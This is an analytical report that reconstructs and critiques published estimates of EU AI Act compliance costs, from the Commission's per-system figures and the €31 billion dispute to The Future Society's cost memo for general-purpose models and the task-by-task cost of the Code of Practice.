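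The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study of German AI startups, still quotes the range for 50 employees as the total cost of complying with the Act for one product in the first year. But the range covers only the quality management route and leaves out the €29,277 for the five requirements. Adding the two would slightly overstate the total, because the documents for each product, at €10,000 to €30,000, seem to include some internal testing that the €29,277 already covers.

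### How the Commission reached €6,000 to €7,000

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) starts from the same five amounts, to the euro. Commission staff then made three reductions.

| Step | Reduction | Cost per system |
|---|---|---|
| All five requirements | None | €29,277 |
| Leave out robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | €18,544 |
| Leave out human oversight | €7,764 | €10,780 |
| Subtract about a third for existing practice | About €3,600 | About €7,200, which the Commission gives as €6,000–7,000 |

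Robustness and accuracy account for almost half of the difference. Commission staff reasoned that any company has to make sure its product works, so the requirement adds a cost only for firms that do not follow normal business procedures. This is convincing for accuracy, because customers notice wrong answers, but less so for resistance to attack. A recruitment tool can sort applications well for years without anybody testing whether an applicant could manipulate it. Security testing makes up €5,000 of the €10,733.

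Human oversight is a cost to the company that uses an AI system rather than the one that sells it, so the European Commission listed it separately, at €5,000 to €8,000 a year. That is reasonable in an estimate for suppliers, but the Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) presents its total as the cost to organisations that "develop or use" high-risk AI. A note in the full assessment shows that the total excludes human oversight, the main cost for users.

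The last reduction, for existing practice, has the weakest basis. Renda and colleagues had no data on how many companies already met each requirement, so they used an index of how intensively each sector uses data, on the theory that data-intensive sectors are better prepared for rules about data. They assumed that the best-prepared sector, information technology, would save 50% of the cost and that the others would save proportionally less, such as 5.6% for transport. They also assumed that the other sectors would catch up over time, raising the average saving from about 9% to 36% by 2025. On these assumptions, the cost of all five requirements falls from €29,277 to €18,629, or 11% of the cost of the reference system.

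The growing discount counts learning as part of the baseline. Much of the assumed increase comes from companies becoming familiar with the law, which makes compliance cheaper but does not make it part of the baseline. The first-year cost should therefore be higher than the €6,000 to €7,000 that the impact assessment specifies for 2025.

The Commission also seems to have counted existing practice twice. Its cut of about a third matches the study's 36%, but the study applied that discount to all five requirements together. Commission staff had already removed the whole cost of robustness and accuracy, which was 37% of the total, on the grounds that companies do this work anyway. They then took another third off what remained. If companies already do most of the work on robustness, the average discount for the other requirements should be smaller than 36%. Without this second cut, the supplier's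 cost would be the €10,780 in the table.

The impact assessment is wrong to call its starting figures a "theoretical maximum". They assume that companies have done nothing yet to comply, but they leave out legal fees and redesign, and they use a wage that most of the consulted experts thought too low. The Commission also describes €6,000 to €7,000 as roughly 4–5% of €170,000, when it is between 3.5% and 4.1%. This rounding makes the law look slightly more expensive than the estimate implies.

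### The missing quality management system

The European Commission adds €3,000 to €7,500 per system for verification, which is what a notified body would charge to review the documents for one product. Together with the €6,000 to €7,000, the total is €9,000 to €14,500. The assessment includes no amount for setting up a quality management system.

Commission staff argued that companies whose products already need outside approval have a quality management system. They presumed that suppliers of remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, have one too, because no customer would risk its reputation on a product without proper quality control. *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), from the US think tank ITIF, reports that Commission staff said most companies making AI systems already had one and that including the cost would be "misleading".

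The experts consulted for the study agreed about established makers of medical devices, but even these companies would have to upgrade their system and have it audited again. The impact assessment prices the audit at €1,000 to €2,000 per day but never multiplies this by a number of days. The study's figures imply that the audit would take 21 to 42 days for a company with 100 employees and cost €32,550 to €65,100, several times the Commission's estimate of the whole verification cost.

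The argument also doesn't cover a large group of companies. Under the proposal, providers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products, including recruitment software, would check their own compliance rather than use a notified body. Like all providers of high-risk systems, they would still need a quality management system. Software companies that have never made a regulated product are the least likely to have one already.

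By the study's figures, a maker of recruitment software with 100 employees, no quality management system and no existing practice that meets the requirements would pay roughly €106,000 to €186,000 for its first product. That is at least 15 times the Commission's €6,000 to €7,000. The company avoids the external audits, but setting up the system, training staff and writing the documents costs €84,900 to €164,900, and the four requirements that fall on suppliers add €21,500. A hospital supplier with an audited system and good testing might come close to the Commission's figure for its fifth or sixth product.

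So both documents are defensible for some companies and badly wrong for others. The Commission compared its estimate of €3,000 to €7,500 with the cost of other certificates, which it put at €25,000 to €35,000 for a French security certificate, about €40,000 for a Dutch one and €25,000 for assessing a laptop. By comparison, its estimate seems low for checking a complex AI system.

### Germany's higher estimate

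A German estimate is higher than either of the EU ones. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, a news article on the Code of Practice, the Federal Statistical Office estimated in 2024 that complying with the Act would cost roughly $600,000 at the start and then $100,000 a year for a high-risk system. The same office helped develop the standard times in the CEPS study, so the difference is probably due more to the tasks, wages or type of company than to the general method.

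The article does not break the figures down, but the yearly amount is close to what Renda and colleagues estimate for a company with a new quality management system. Their €71,400 for audit and maintenance, plus €12,800 for the staff posts under the five requirements, comes to €84,200, or about $99,000 at the exchange rate they used. The match may be a coincidence, but an estimate without a quality management system could hardly reach $100,000 a year. The starting cost is harder to explain, because even the top of the CEPS range for a new system, with the five requirements added, comes to only about $423,000. Higher wages, legal advice or a more complex product could account for the rest.

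The $600,000 figure should carry less weight than the CEPS figures, which anyone can recalculate, because the article gives neither the assumptions nor the type of company. The higher figure still casts doubt on the idea that €29,277 was a maximum.

Another official German document, the federal government's bill to implement the AI Act (Bundesregierung, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026), puts the cost to business at zero. German bills have to state their compliance cost for citizens, business and the administration. The entry for business is "Keiner" (none) because companies' duties come directly from the EU regulation and the bill adds no new ones. The entry is correct for the bill, but it does not measure what the AI Act costs German companies.

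The bill estimates that it would cost the public administration about €49 million a year, plus a one-time €4 million. About two thirds of the yearly amount would fall on the states and municipalities. In 2021 the European Commission had expected each member state, including Germany, the largest, to need between one and 25 full-time staff for supervision. Germany's main supervisor, the Federal Network Agency, would alone need 43 posts.

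No one can yet use companies' own accounts to tell which estimate of the cost to business is most accurate, because the EU's Digital Omnibus has postponed the high-risk duties until at least December 2027.

### No price for general-purpose models

None of these figures covers the duties that matter most to frontier developers, those for general-purpose AI models. Governments and members of parliament added these duties to the 2021 proposal during the negotiations, after the Commission had published its assessment.

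The omission stems from an assumption about what the law would cover. Renda and colleagues divided the AI market into layers, with the large technology companies that provide infrastructure at the top and the users of finished products at the bottom. To keep the calculation simple, they assumed that the law would apply only to products sold to end users. Developers' work further up would come under the rules once it reached the market as part of such a product. The final Act instead places duties directly on the companies that provide the models.

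Neither the impact assessment nor the Code of Practice estimates the cost of the new duties. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* notes that the Code's only remark about cost is that assessing and mitigating systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources".

Filling the gap with the 17% would give a meaningless result. For Larkspur's model, which cost $400 million to train, 17% would be $68 million a year, whereas Larkspur's entire direct compliance cost in the earlier example is $3.5 million before the regulator's fee. The reference system costs about as much as a few employees for a year, and a company can document it in a few weeks. A frontier model costs over a thousand times more to develop, but the documentation doesn't grow in proportion.

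The individual prices are not much better suited to this purpose, although The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, later reused some of them in its estimate for general-purpose models. The duties priced in the study and those for general-purpose models both include technical documentation, but the study did not price adversarial testing of a model with systemic risk. It allowed €5,000 for security testing, which buys about 25 hours of an outside expert's time at the rate it quotes. The study's wage is also far too low, since Larkspur pays its staff about $200 an hour.

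The method transfers better than the numbers, but for a general-purpose model every input has to come from somewhere other than the 2021 assessment.

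## From one system to a whole economy: the €31 billion dispute

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, part of the US think tank ITIF, estimated in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that the proposed AI Act would cost Europe's economy €31 billion over five years. Its analyst Benjamin Mueller based the figure on the CEPS study behind the Commission's impact assessment, though he presented it as a calculation from the assessment itself. The CEPS study's own total for the same five years and requirements is about €2.4 billion. Both totals use the same cost per system, so the dispute is about how many systems would incur that cost and how much of the work companies already do.

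### From a system to a total

An estimator can scale up a cost per system with one multiplication:

Total cost per year = AI spending × share regulated × cost rate × share of the work not already done

The cost rate is compliance cost as a share of development cost. Renda and colleagues put it at 17.2% in the CEPS study. The last term removes the baseline. Some estimates instead use the share of firms that do not yet comply, which gives the same result if every firm meets either all of the requirements or none.

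For AI spending, the team took two commercial forecasts of the global market and assumed that Europe would account for 22% of it, its share of the market for AI software. On the higher forecast, European spending would grow by 44% a year, from €10.7 billion in 2020 to €66.3 billion in 2025. On the lower one it would reach only €31.7 billion. The team also assumed that 10% of systems would be high-risk. With the higher forecast and the 36% discount for existing practice, the calculation for 2025 is:

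€66.3 billion × 10% × 17.2% × 64% = about €730 million

Every estimate that uses this multiplication mistakenly applies the 17.2%, a share of development cost, to forecasts of sales. If a company spends €170,000 developing a system and sells it to 50 customers for €20,000 each, the formula treats the €1 million in revenue as almost six systems, although the company has to document only one. The total is therefore likely to be too high for software with many customers.

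### Reconstructing the €31 billion

The CEPS study's tables contain everything needed to reproduce Mueller's total.

| Calculation for 2021–25, using the higher forecast | Total |
|---|---|
| European spending on AI | €182.0 billion |
| 17.2% of all that spending | €31.3 billion |
| The same, minus existing practice | €24.2 billion |
| 10% of that, for high-risk systems only | €2.4 billion |

The €31 billion in the second row is what the Act would cost if every AI system in Europe were high-risk and no company already did any of the required work. Using the higher forecast is defensible, since Renda and colleagues considered it more likely. The lower one would give €13.6 billion. Mueller's figure for 2025 alone, €10.9 billion, is slightly below the study's €11.4 billion, and rounding the rate to 17% does not explain the difference.

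CEPS suspects that he reached his estimate for small businesses by adding the study's maximum one-off cost for a company with no quality management system, €330,050, to its yearly maintenance cost of €71,400. The total is €401,450, close to his "up to €400,000". He then compared this with a business with a turnover of €10 million. The 40% fall in profit follows if the business makes a profit of €1 million, or 10% of turnover.

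Mueller also predicted that compliance costs would reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. This figure is probably the 17% surcharge restated. The technology news site Tech Monitor reported the lost investment as €10.9 billion, the same amount as the yearly compliance cost. If companies pay for compliance out of a fixed AI budget, the lost investment is the money spent on compliance, and adding the two figures would count it twice. A 17% surcharge would then reduce other AI spending by about 15%, not 20%.

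### The replies from CEPS and the Commission

CEPS replied in September 2021 that Mueller had not accounted for the share of AI systems that are high-risk or for what companies already do to meet the requirements. Both objections are correct, and together they explain the whole gap between the €31.3 billion and €2.4 billion estimates.

A Commission official made the same points to Tech Monitor and added that companies have to make their products robust and accurate anyway. Mueller answered that, if so, the law was unnecessary. The official replied that safety and fundamental rights "cannot be left to the good will of companies". Mueller's answer doesn't justify his total, but it does limit what the law's defenders can claim. Work that companies already do adds nothing to the law's cost or benefits, so defenders whose cost estimate assumes that companies already do much of what the law requires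 should not also claim that it will greatly improve safety.

The total that CEPS defended is also incomplete. It covers the five requirements but not certification, which the study estimates would add €2.0 billion over the same period, bringing the total to €4.4 billion. To estimate certification costs, Renda and colleagues assumed that a notified body would examine every high-risk product individually, although companies probably could not use that route. Neither total includes quality management systems.

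Mueller told a reporter, in an article that ITIF republished, that his figure did include quality management systems. The €400,000 does, but anyone can reproduce the €31 billion without their cost. They do not fit the scaling formula, because a company pays for its quality management system once, however much it spends on AI. By the study's figures, every 10,000 companies with 100 employees and no existing system would add €1.9 billion to €3.3 billion in one-off costs. Nobody in the dispute estimated how many such companies there were.

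The €400,000 figure is a maximum for a company with 100 employees, but the Center applied it to businesses with up to 50. The study's estimate for a company of that size is €216,000 to €319,000, which would be 22% to 32% of a €1 million profit in the first year. Yearly maintenance costs would be about 7% after that.

The Commission official called the €400,000 a "truly exceptional case", again arguing that most of these companies already have a quality management system. Mueller replied that a law that is cheap only for companies with such a system favours established firms over newcomers. Renda and colleagues had similarly said that the one-off cost might deter new entrants but would matter less to companies that had already invested. The €400,000 is a reasonable upper estimate for a newcomer with 100 employees but far too high as an average.

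### How many systems are high-risk?

Mueller said the debate "rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk". He called the study's 10% figure arbitrary and proposed 35%, which he based on the combined economic output of sectors such as education, finance, health and IT, about €3.4 trillion.

CEPS objected that the Act regulates particular uses, not whole sectors. In education, the proposal covered systems that assess students or decide on their admission. A university that uses AI to schedule lectures counts towards Mueller's 35%, but its scheduling system would not be high-risk. Even if 35% were correct, the five-year total would be €11.0 billion instead of €31 billion, and €8.5 billion after accounting for existing practice.

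There is little evidence for the 10% either. Renda and colleagues describe the share as "unknown", and the Commission's impact assessment gives only an expected range of 5% to 15%. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, asked the Parliament to commission a substitute assessment, partly to check this assumption. His *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* also questioned the wage of €32 an hour and the omission of legal advice. These criticisms were fair, but he repeated Mueller's 35% and wrote that a quality management system costs "at least €400,000", when the study gave that figure as the maximum.

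Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) argued in *More Than Meets The AI* that the proposal defined AI so broadly that it would regulate a wide range of ordinary software. If so, the main error would be in the first term of the formula, because forecasts of the AI market leave out most ordinary software.

In a 2022 survey by the German organisation appliedAI, about a third of 113 European AI start-ups expected their systems to count as high-risk. The following year, appliedAI classified 106 AI systems used in business and found that 18% were high-risk, 42% were not and 40% were unclear, so the high-risk share could have been from 18% to 58%. Neither sample was representative, and both exercises used drafts of the Act. The final version exempts some systems in the listed areas if they pose no significant risk, which should lower the share. Still, both results are above the Commission's range, and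 the number of unclear cases suggests that many companies would have to pay for legal advice to find out whether the rules apply to them.

The formula also requires the high-risk share of spending, while appliedAI counted companies and systems. The two shares are equal only if high-risk systems cost the same as others, which Renda and colleagues assumed. They also pointed out that the law would lower the share, because some companies would avoid high-risk products. This would reduce total compliance costs, but the abandoned products would be an indirect cost.

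### Which assumption matters most

The table below shows the cost of the five requirements in 2025, in billions of euros, using the higher spending forecast and the 17.2% rate.

| Share of AI spending that is high-risk | No existing practice | 36% of the work already done | 75% already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (bottom of the Commission's range) | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 10% (CEPS study) | 1.14 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
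| 18% (systems appliedAI found clearly high-risk) | 2.05 | 1.31 | 0.51 |
| 35% (Mueller's share of the economy) | 3.99 | 2.54 | 1.00 |
| 100% (implied by the €31 billion) | 11.41 | 7.26 | 2.85 |

The 75% column is close to the total reduction the Commission made to reach €6,000 to €7,000 per system, although part of that reduction only moved costs from suppliers to users.

Raising the regulated share from 5% to 35% multiplies the total by seven, while raising existing practice from nothing to 75% divides it by four. Mueller was therefore right that the high-risk share matters more, but his headline figure used a share of 100%, which he did not defend. The two assumptions are also connected, because a broad definition of high-risk would bring in more companies that have never dealt with product regulation and would have done less of the work already. A high share therefore probably belongs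 with one of the first two columns.

The amount of AI spending, which the table holds fixed, may be just as uncertain. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (2021) projected that AI investment in the EU would reach €22.4 billion in 2025, about a third of the €66.3 billion in the higher forecast. According to Tech Policy Press' *Private Investors Are Steering Europe’s AI Race*, the OECD put that investment at roughly €257 billion for 2023, eight times the higher forecast for that year. These organisations can't all have been measuring the same thing, so an estimator should check what a spending figure includes before using it to calculate compliance costs.

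### Estimates for a single company

Estimating the cost to one company doesn't require the high-risk share or a market forecast. Haataja and Bryson took this approach in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (2021), an independent analysis of the costs to organisations that provide or use AI. They criticised both the Commission's and the Center's figures, and left the effect on the whole economy for later. This order makes sense because an error in the cost per company carries over into any total built on it.

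The choice of base matters for a single company too. In *The AI Act*, Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues (2022), from the consultancy Intellera, modelled an AI provider with 150 employees, 50 of them developers, and revenue of €23.2 million. They calculated the provider's compliance cost in four ways.

| Scenario | Cost | Share of revenue | Full-time staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEPS rate applied to the value of the company's AI sales | €3,977,779 | 17.3% | 70.6 |
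| CEPS rate applied to research and development spending | €610,947 | 2.7% | 10.8 |
| Software subscriptions and staff time for each task | €301,200 | 1.3% | 2.75 |
| The same, with help from public innovation hubs and test facilities | €229,444 | 1.0% | 2.02 |

The first scenario applies the method behind the €31 billion estimate to one company. It implies that almost half of the workforce would work only on compliance, and that compliance staff would outnumber developers by 20. No company would organise itself like this, which is good evidence against applying the 17% to sales. Applying it to research spending instead reduces the estimated cost by 85% for the same law and company.

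The third scenario deserves the most weight, because readers can question each subscription and task separately. Pellegrino and colleagues describe their work as a first attempt that still needs testing against real companies. The saving in the fourth scenario also depends on the hubs offering the right services in time, and if they do, taxpayers bear some of the cost.

### A model of what happens after compliance

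Voss had also complained that the impact assessment ignored second-order effects, such as small companies deciding not to invest in AI. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), a study for the UK government, addresses this criticism. It describes a model of how AI rules would affect the revenue of British AI companies up to 2032. The model compares two regulatory scenarios with a baseline in which the EU adopts the AI Act and the UK has no AI law of its own.

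The model works in stages:

- AI companies see what compliance will cost. They decide how much to pass on to customers, how much to cut from research and whether to leave the market.
- Venture capital investors adjust their funding at the same time, which changes small and medium-sized companies' revenue a year later.
- Customers react to higher prices. Regulation can also change how far they trust AI, and so how much of it they buy and how much data they share.

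In this model, regulation can increase revenue as well as reduce it, because trust can rise. Compliance totals such as the €31 billion and the €2.4 billion include only costs.

The consultancy also avoided confusing sales with systems by counting distinct products, since a company has to comply once for each. It assumed that small, medium and large AI firms have two, five and ten products respectively, which gives about 4,100 products for the 1,506 AI firms in the UK in 2020. Dividing the same firms' revenue of £7.8 billion by the CEPS reference value of about £150,000 would give more than 50,000 systems, over 12 times as many. The real products are probably larger than the reference system and would cost more to document, so the gap in total cost may be smaller. But the difference in the counts shows how much the CEPS approach depends on using revenue to measure development.

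The inputs to the UK model are weaker than its structure. A government survey found that 40% of businesses directed their AI spending towards in-house development, and Frontier Economics assumed that 40% of AI spending went there too. That is correct only if those businesses spend as much on average as the others. The model includes compliance costs for companies outside the AI industry that develop their own systems, but no later effects on them. It also leaves out productivity losses among companies that buy AI. Frontier Economics asks readers to treat the results as "indications rather than projections". The model is more useful for identifying effects to investigate than for estimating indirect costs.

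### The figures without their conditions

The 17% and €400,000 figures are still cited. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) write that bringing "some AI systems and models" into compliance may cost as much as €400,000, and that the Act may add as much as 17% to development costs. They present both figures as upper limits, but they do not mention the missing quality management system or the absence of existing practice. They also apply the €400,000 to models, whose costs the CEPS study did not estimate. One of their two sources for the €400,000 is the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, which predates the AI Act. Their source for the 17% is the CEPS article explaining why people should not apply that figure generally.

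Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, cite the same article for the claim that compliance could account for up to 17% of a system's total expense. But the 17% is a share of the development cost alone, and the €29,277 compliance cost is just under 15% of development and compliance combined. They add that complying with several countries' laws would raise the percentage, but this is true only of work that one country's documents don't already cover.

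In March 2026, Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, reused the original headline as the title of an article, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026). She argued for moving products such as machinery and medical devices to a more flexible part of the Act. She wrote that a company with 50 workers would face initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000, plus up to €150,000 a year. The €320,000 figure is the top of the CEPS range for a company of that size and already includes a year of maintenance. The €600,000 figure, from the German AI Association, includes €300,000 that is an annual cost according to her own reference.

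The CEPS figure is also for companies with no quality management system, yet Bonefeld-Dahl applied it to industries that, as she notes, already follow some of the world's strictest product rules. Companies in those industries are among the most likely to have such a system. She also repeats the 40% fall in profits and the 20% fall in AI investment. DIGITALEUROPE's own estimate of the Act's cost is €3.3 billion a year, much lower than the title suggests. At that rate, reaching €31 billion would take more than nine years.

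Both figures come from calculations for high-risk systems, so neither describes a frontier developer. For Larkspur, 17% is far too high and €400,000 is far too low, because that sum would pay for roughly one of the six employees who do the compliance work. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) separately estimated compliance costs for general-purpose models, starting from the cost of building one.

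## Estimating what general-purpose model rules cost a developer

The most detailed published estimate for general-purpose models is a memo that The Future Society released in December 2023, shortly before the final negotiations on the AI Act. The memo puts the cost of compliance at about €0.8 million to €1.4 million per model, or 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment needed to build it. The euro amounts are easy to reproduce and reasonable for the work they cover. The percentages are less reliable, because the investment includes the full price of the chips used for training. If it included only the share of the chips' value that a training run uses up, the figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 would rise from 0.22% to 2.7%.

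### How the memo reaches its totals

The memo prices three kinds of work for models of four sizes.

| Training compute | Internal evaluation | Outside evaluation | Documentation and quality management | Total | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €362,500 | €101,162 | €360,000 | €823,662 | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €483,333 | €137,948 | €360,000 | €981,281 | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 (about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP) | €507,500 | €160,939 | €360,000 | €1,028,439 | 0.22% |
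| 10^26 FLOP | €644,042 | €410,201 | €360,000 | €1,414,243 | 0.07% |

The memo gives some of these amounts only as percentages, but its assumptions are detailed enough to recalculate them. The 1.34% and 0.22% can be reproduced only by dividing the compliance cost by the sum of the investment and the compliance cost. Dividing by the investment alone gives 1.36% and 0.23%, so the choice makes little difference.

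Internal evaluation is the largest item in every row. The Future Society assumed that each model needs five extra staff for a baseline of three months: three in legal or operations roles on €200,000 a year each, and two researchers on €424,906 each, the highest salary it found in a job advertisement from Anthropic. That comes to about €362,500. It also assumed that the work takes a third longer with every tenfold increase in compute, so it lasts four months at 10^25 FLOP and more than five at 10^26.

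The memo cites evidence that more capable models are harder to keep safe, but that evidence doesn't establish the rate of a third. The rate has little effect on the conclusion, though. If the work instead doubled with each tenfold increase in compute, internal evaluation at 10^26 FLOP would cost €1.45 million and the total would be €2.2 million, still only 0.11% of the memo's investment figure.

The memo's estimate for outside evaluation includes ten days a month of an expert's time at $3,000 a day, help from the equivalent of 1.5 of the developer's staff, and a flat €30,000 for the evaluator's other costs. The flat amount is based on product approvals in other industries, which range from €4,500 for low-voltage equipment to €55,000 for construction products. A one-month evaluation costs about €92,000. A 10^26 model needs a three-month evaluation, which costs about €216,000.

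The Future Society also assumed that some models would fail their first evaluation and need a second: 10% of them at 10^24 FLOP, 50% at 10^25, 75% at GPT-4's size and 90% at 10^26. At 10^26, this means an average of 1.9 evaluations at €216,000 each, which gives the €410,201 in the last row. The memo includes no data to support these failure rates, and the final rules contain no evaluation that a model must pass. Under the Code of Practice, developers decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, taking outside results into account.

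The flat €360,000 consists of €330,000 for a quality management system and €30,000 for technical documentation, both from the top of ranges published with the 2021 impact assessment. The €330,000 already includes documentation for one product, so the memo counts some documentation twice. It also includes the full cost of the quality management system for every model, although a company sets up that system only once.

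### What the totals leave out

The memo estimates the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's June 2023 draft, which never became law. The Future Society called its estimate an upper bound because Article 28b was the most demanding version under negotiation. That is fair for quality management, since the final Act does not require model providers to have a quality management system. But it is wrong for the total, because the final Act adds requirements for incident reports and a copyright policy. The memo also leaves out the cost of two Article 28b requirements, cybersecurity and a public summary of copyrighted training data.

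The final Act also changed which providers must evaluate their models. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is now well below the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, so its provider normally needs only the documentation, the copyright policy and the training summary. The memo's €463,662 for evaluating such a model no longer applies. Its highest and most cautious figure, 1.34%, therefore includes the cost of duties that the provider of a model that size does not have.

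The memo rightly counts only spending beyond existing practice. Its five staff are in addition to the testing teams it assumes every affected company already has. OpenAI and Anthropic had such teams in 2023, but a newcomer might not. Employing ten people for a year at the memo's average salary would cost €2.9 million, almost three times its total for GPT-4. The memo also leaves out overheads and the cost of computing power for running the tests.

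The memo's totals also leave out the cost of delay. If outside evaluation takes three months and has to finish before release, it may hold up a launch. Larkspur, the hypothetical developer, earns $8 million a week in profit from a new model, so a week's delay could cost it more than five times the memo's highest total. A developer can avoid much of this delay by testing while it is still improving the model.

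The Future Society used its results to recommend stricter rules, so it had a reason to estimate low. Yet several of its inputs raise the total, including San Francisco salaries, repeat evaluations and the top of the 2021 ranges. Its choices about which duties to leave out and what to divide the total by more clearly favor its position.

### How the denominator changes the percentage

According to the memo, building GPT-4 required an investment of €457 million: €289 million for chips, €124 million for other hardware, €41 million for a year's staff costs and €2 million for energy. The chip figure assumes 25,000 units at $12,500 each. As a check, The Future Society took OpenAI's reported spending on computing and data in 2022, over $400 million, and assigned 70% of it to chips. The two methods give similar results, but the second attributes a company's computing spending for a whole year to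 a single model.

The memo argues for counting the full cost of the chips because cloud companies often lacked large enough clusters to rent out, so leading developers had to buy their own. The ability to raise that capital was what kept competitors out. The memo also treats compliance as an investment that improves a company's reputation and its access to business customers. These arguments work for judging whether a company that can afford to enter the market can also afford to comply, but less well for estimating the cost of each model. The chips can train later models and serve customers after the first training run ends, so if a company trains four models on the same chips, the memo's method counts the same purchase four times. By contrast, most of the compliance cost is staff time, which the company has to pay for again with the next model.

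An amortised cost avoids this by counting only the share of the hardware's life that a model's training uses up. On that basis, GPT-4's training cost about $41 million, or €38 million at the memo's exchange rate. The memo's own inputs give a similar amount. If the hardware lasts four years and training takes three months, the run uses up a sixteenth of the €413 million, or about €26 million.

| What the €1.03 million is divided by | Amount | Share |
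|---|---|---|
| Hardware bought in full, staff and energy, as in the memo | €457 million | 0.22% |
| Amortised training cost | €38 million | 2.7% |
| Amortised training cost plus the memo's staff costs | €79 million | 1.3% |

The compliance cost is the same in all three rows. The last row is probably the fairest measure of the burden for one model, because an amortised training cost normally covers hardware and energy but not the researchers. Even 2.7% is hardly prohibitive, but it is no longer "negligible", the memo's word.

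GPT-4 dates from March 2023, and leading models now cost much more. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity* that the cost of building a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Three years of growth at those rates would raise $41 million to between $330 million and $1.8 billion. The memo's total for a 10^26 model, about $1.5 million, is 0.09% to 0.5% of that. It would be 0.4% of the cost of Larkspur's $400 million model.

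These training costs are projections, since developers rarely publish what a model cost. Even so, the compliance estimate could be far off without changing the conclusion, because compliance would have to cost between $9 million and $48 million per model to take up 2.7% of today's training costs. Belfield (2024) asserts in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that compliance would be "a small fraction" of development cost. He gives no figure, but these estimates support his claim for the most expensive models.

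Compliance costs are a larger share of training costs for models that only just pass the threshold. At GPT-4's amortised rate, training with 10^25 FLOP costs about $19 million, and the memo's total compliance cost for such a model is about $1.1 million, or 5.6% of that. If cheaper chips brought the training cost down to $5 million, the share would be 21%. Because the threshold is fixed in FLOP, it covers cheaper models as computing gets cheaper, so the share can rise for companies near the threshold even as it falls for the leading developers.

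### Tasks in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice is a better starting point for a new estimate than Article 28b, because it breaks the enacted duties down into tasks. The European Parliament's research service, in a briefing by EPRS (2025), counts 40 measures in the final version. Three concern transparency, five copyright, and the other 32 safety and security. Grouped by the work involved, they look like this:

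| Task | When the cost arises | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Model documentation form | Each model, then updates | €30,000 in the memo |
| Answers to the AI Office and to companies that build on the model | Each request | None known |
| Copyright policy, complaints channel and crawler rules | Once per company, then upkeep | None known |
| Safeguards against infringing output | Each model | None known |
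| Safety framework and risk governance | Once per company, then a yearly review | None known; the memo's €330,000 for quality management is the nearest |
| Risk assessment and internal evaluation | Each model, with lighter tests throughout | €362,500–644,042 in the memo |
| Outside evaluation | Each model, unless exempt | €101,162–410,201 in the memo |
| Model report | Each model, then usually every six months for the most capable | None known |
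| Incident reporting | A permanent system, plus each incident | None known |
| Security | Mostly per company, rising with the models' capabilities | None known |

Only the documentation, copyright and output tasks apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. The rest apply to models with systemic risk.

**Documentation.** *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) includes a form for recording details such as the model's size, its training data and the energy used to train it. The recommended lengths of the written answers add up to about 3,000 words. If Larkspur's staff needed 150 hours at $200 an hour to collect the information and write it up, the form would cost $30,000, close to the memo's figure.

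Answering questions from companies that build on a model could cost its provider more than filling in the form. Providers have to give these companies any further information they need, normally within 14 days. Two hundred requests a year at two hours each would cost Larkspur $80,000 a year. The cost depends on how many customers a provider has and how good its first set of documents is. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the transparency chapter unless their model poses systemic risk.

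The copyright chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a single policy document, a contact point and a way for rightsholders to complain, all of which are cheap. The law firm Paul, Weiss calls the policy a "fairly loose requirement" in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* and expects the AI Office to supply a template.

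The rules for web crawlers are harder to price. Crawlers must obey robots.txt, a file in which a website states what they may collect, and other widely adopted ways of opting out. In December 2025 the Commission was still consulting on which of these should count, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025). Until that is settled, anyone estimating the cost has to assume how many formats a crawler must recognise. The programming may cost a developer much less than losing data or having to license it. Those data costs are indirect, and part of them would exist without the AI Act, because EU copyright law already lets rightsholders opt out of text and data mining.

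*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a safety framework that sets out how the company assesses risks, which levels of risk it accepts and who is responsible. The company must review this framework at least every 12 months. Larger companies are also expected to have a board committee oversee the risks and to make an executive outside research and product development responsible for monitoring them.

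Drafting a safety framework costs a developer less than deciding which risks to accept and following that decision when it is inconvenient, which takes far more of senior managers' time. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, put a sample framework in the public domain in August 2025. Its later *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) also draws on California's SB 53, so a company can use much of one document in both Europe and California.

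Before releasing a model, the provider must assess at least four risks: harmful manipulation, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It sends the AI Office a report that justifies the release and includes the relevant test results, with at least five random samples from each evaluation. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

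That guideline can be used to check the memo's price. If one outside expert spent 20 days on each of the four risks at $3,000 a day, the fees would be $240,000. The memo budgets $30,000 in expert fees for a one-month evaluation and $90,000 for a three-month one. The work under the Code could cost less if one test covers several risks, or more if each risk needs a team.

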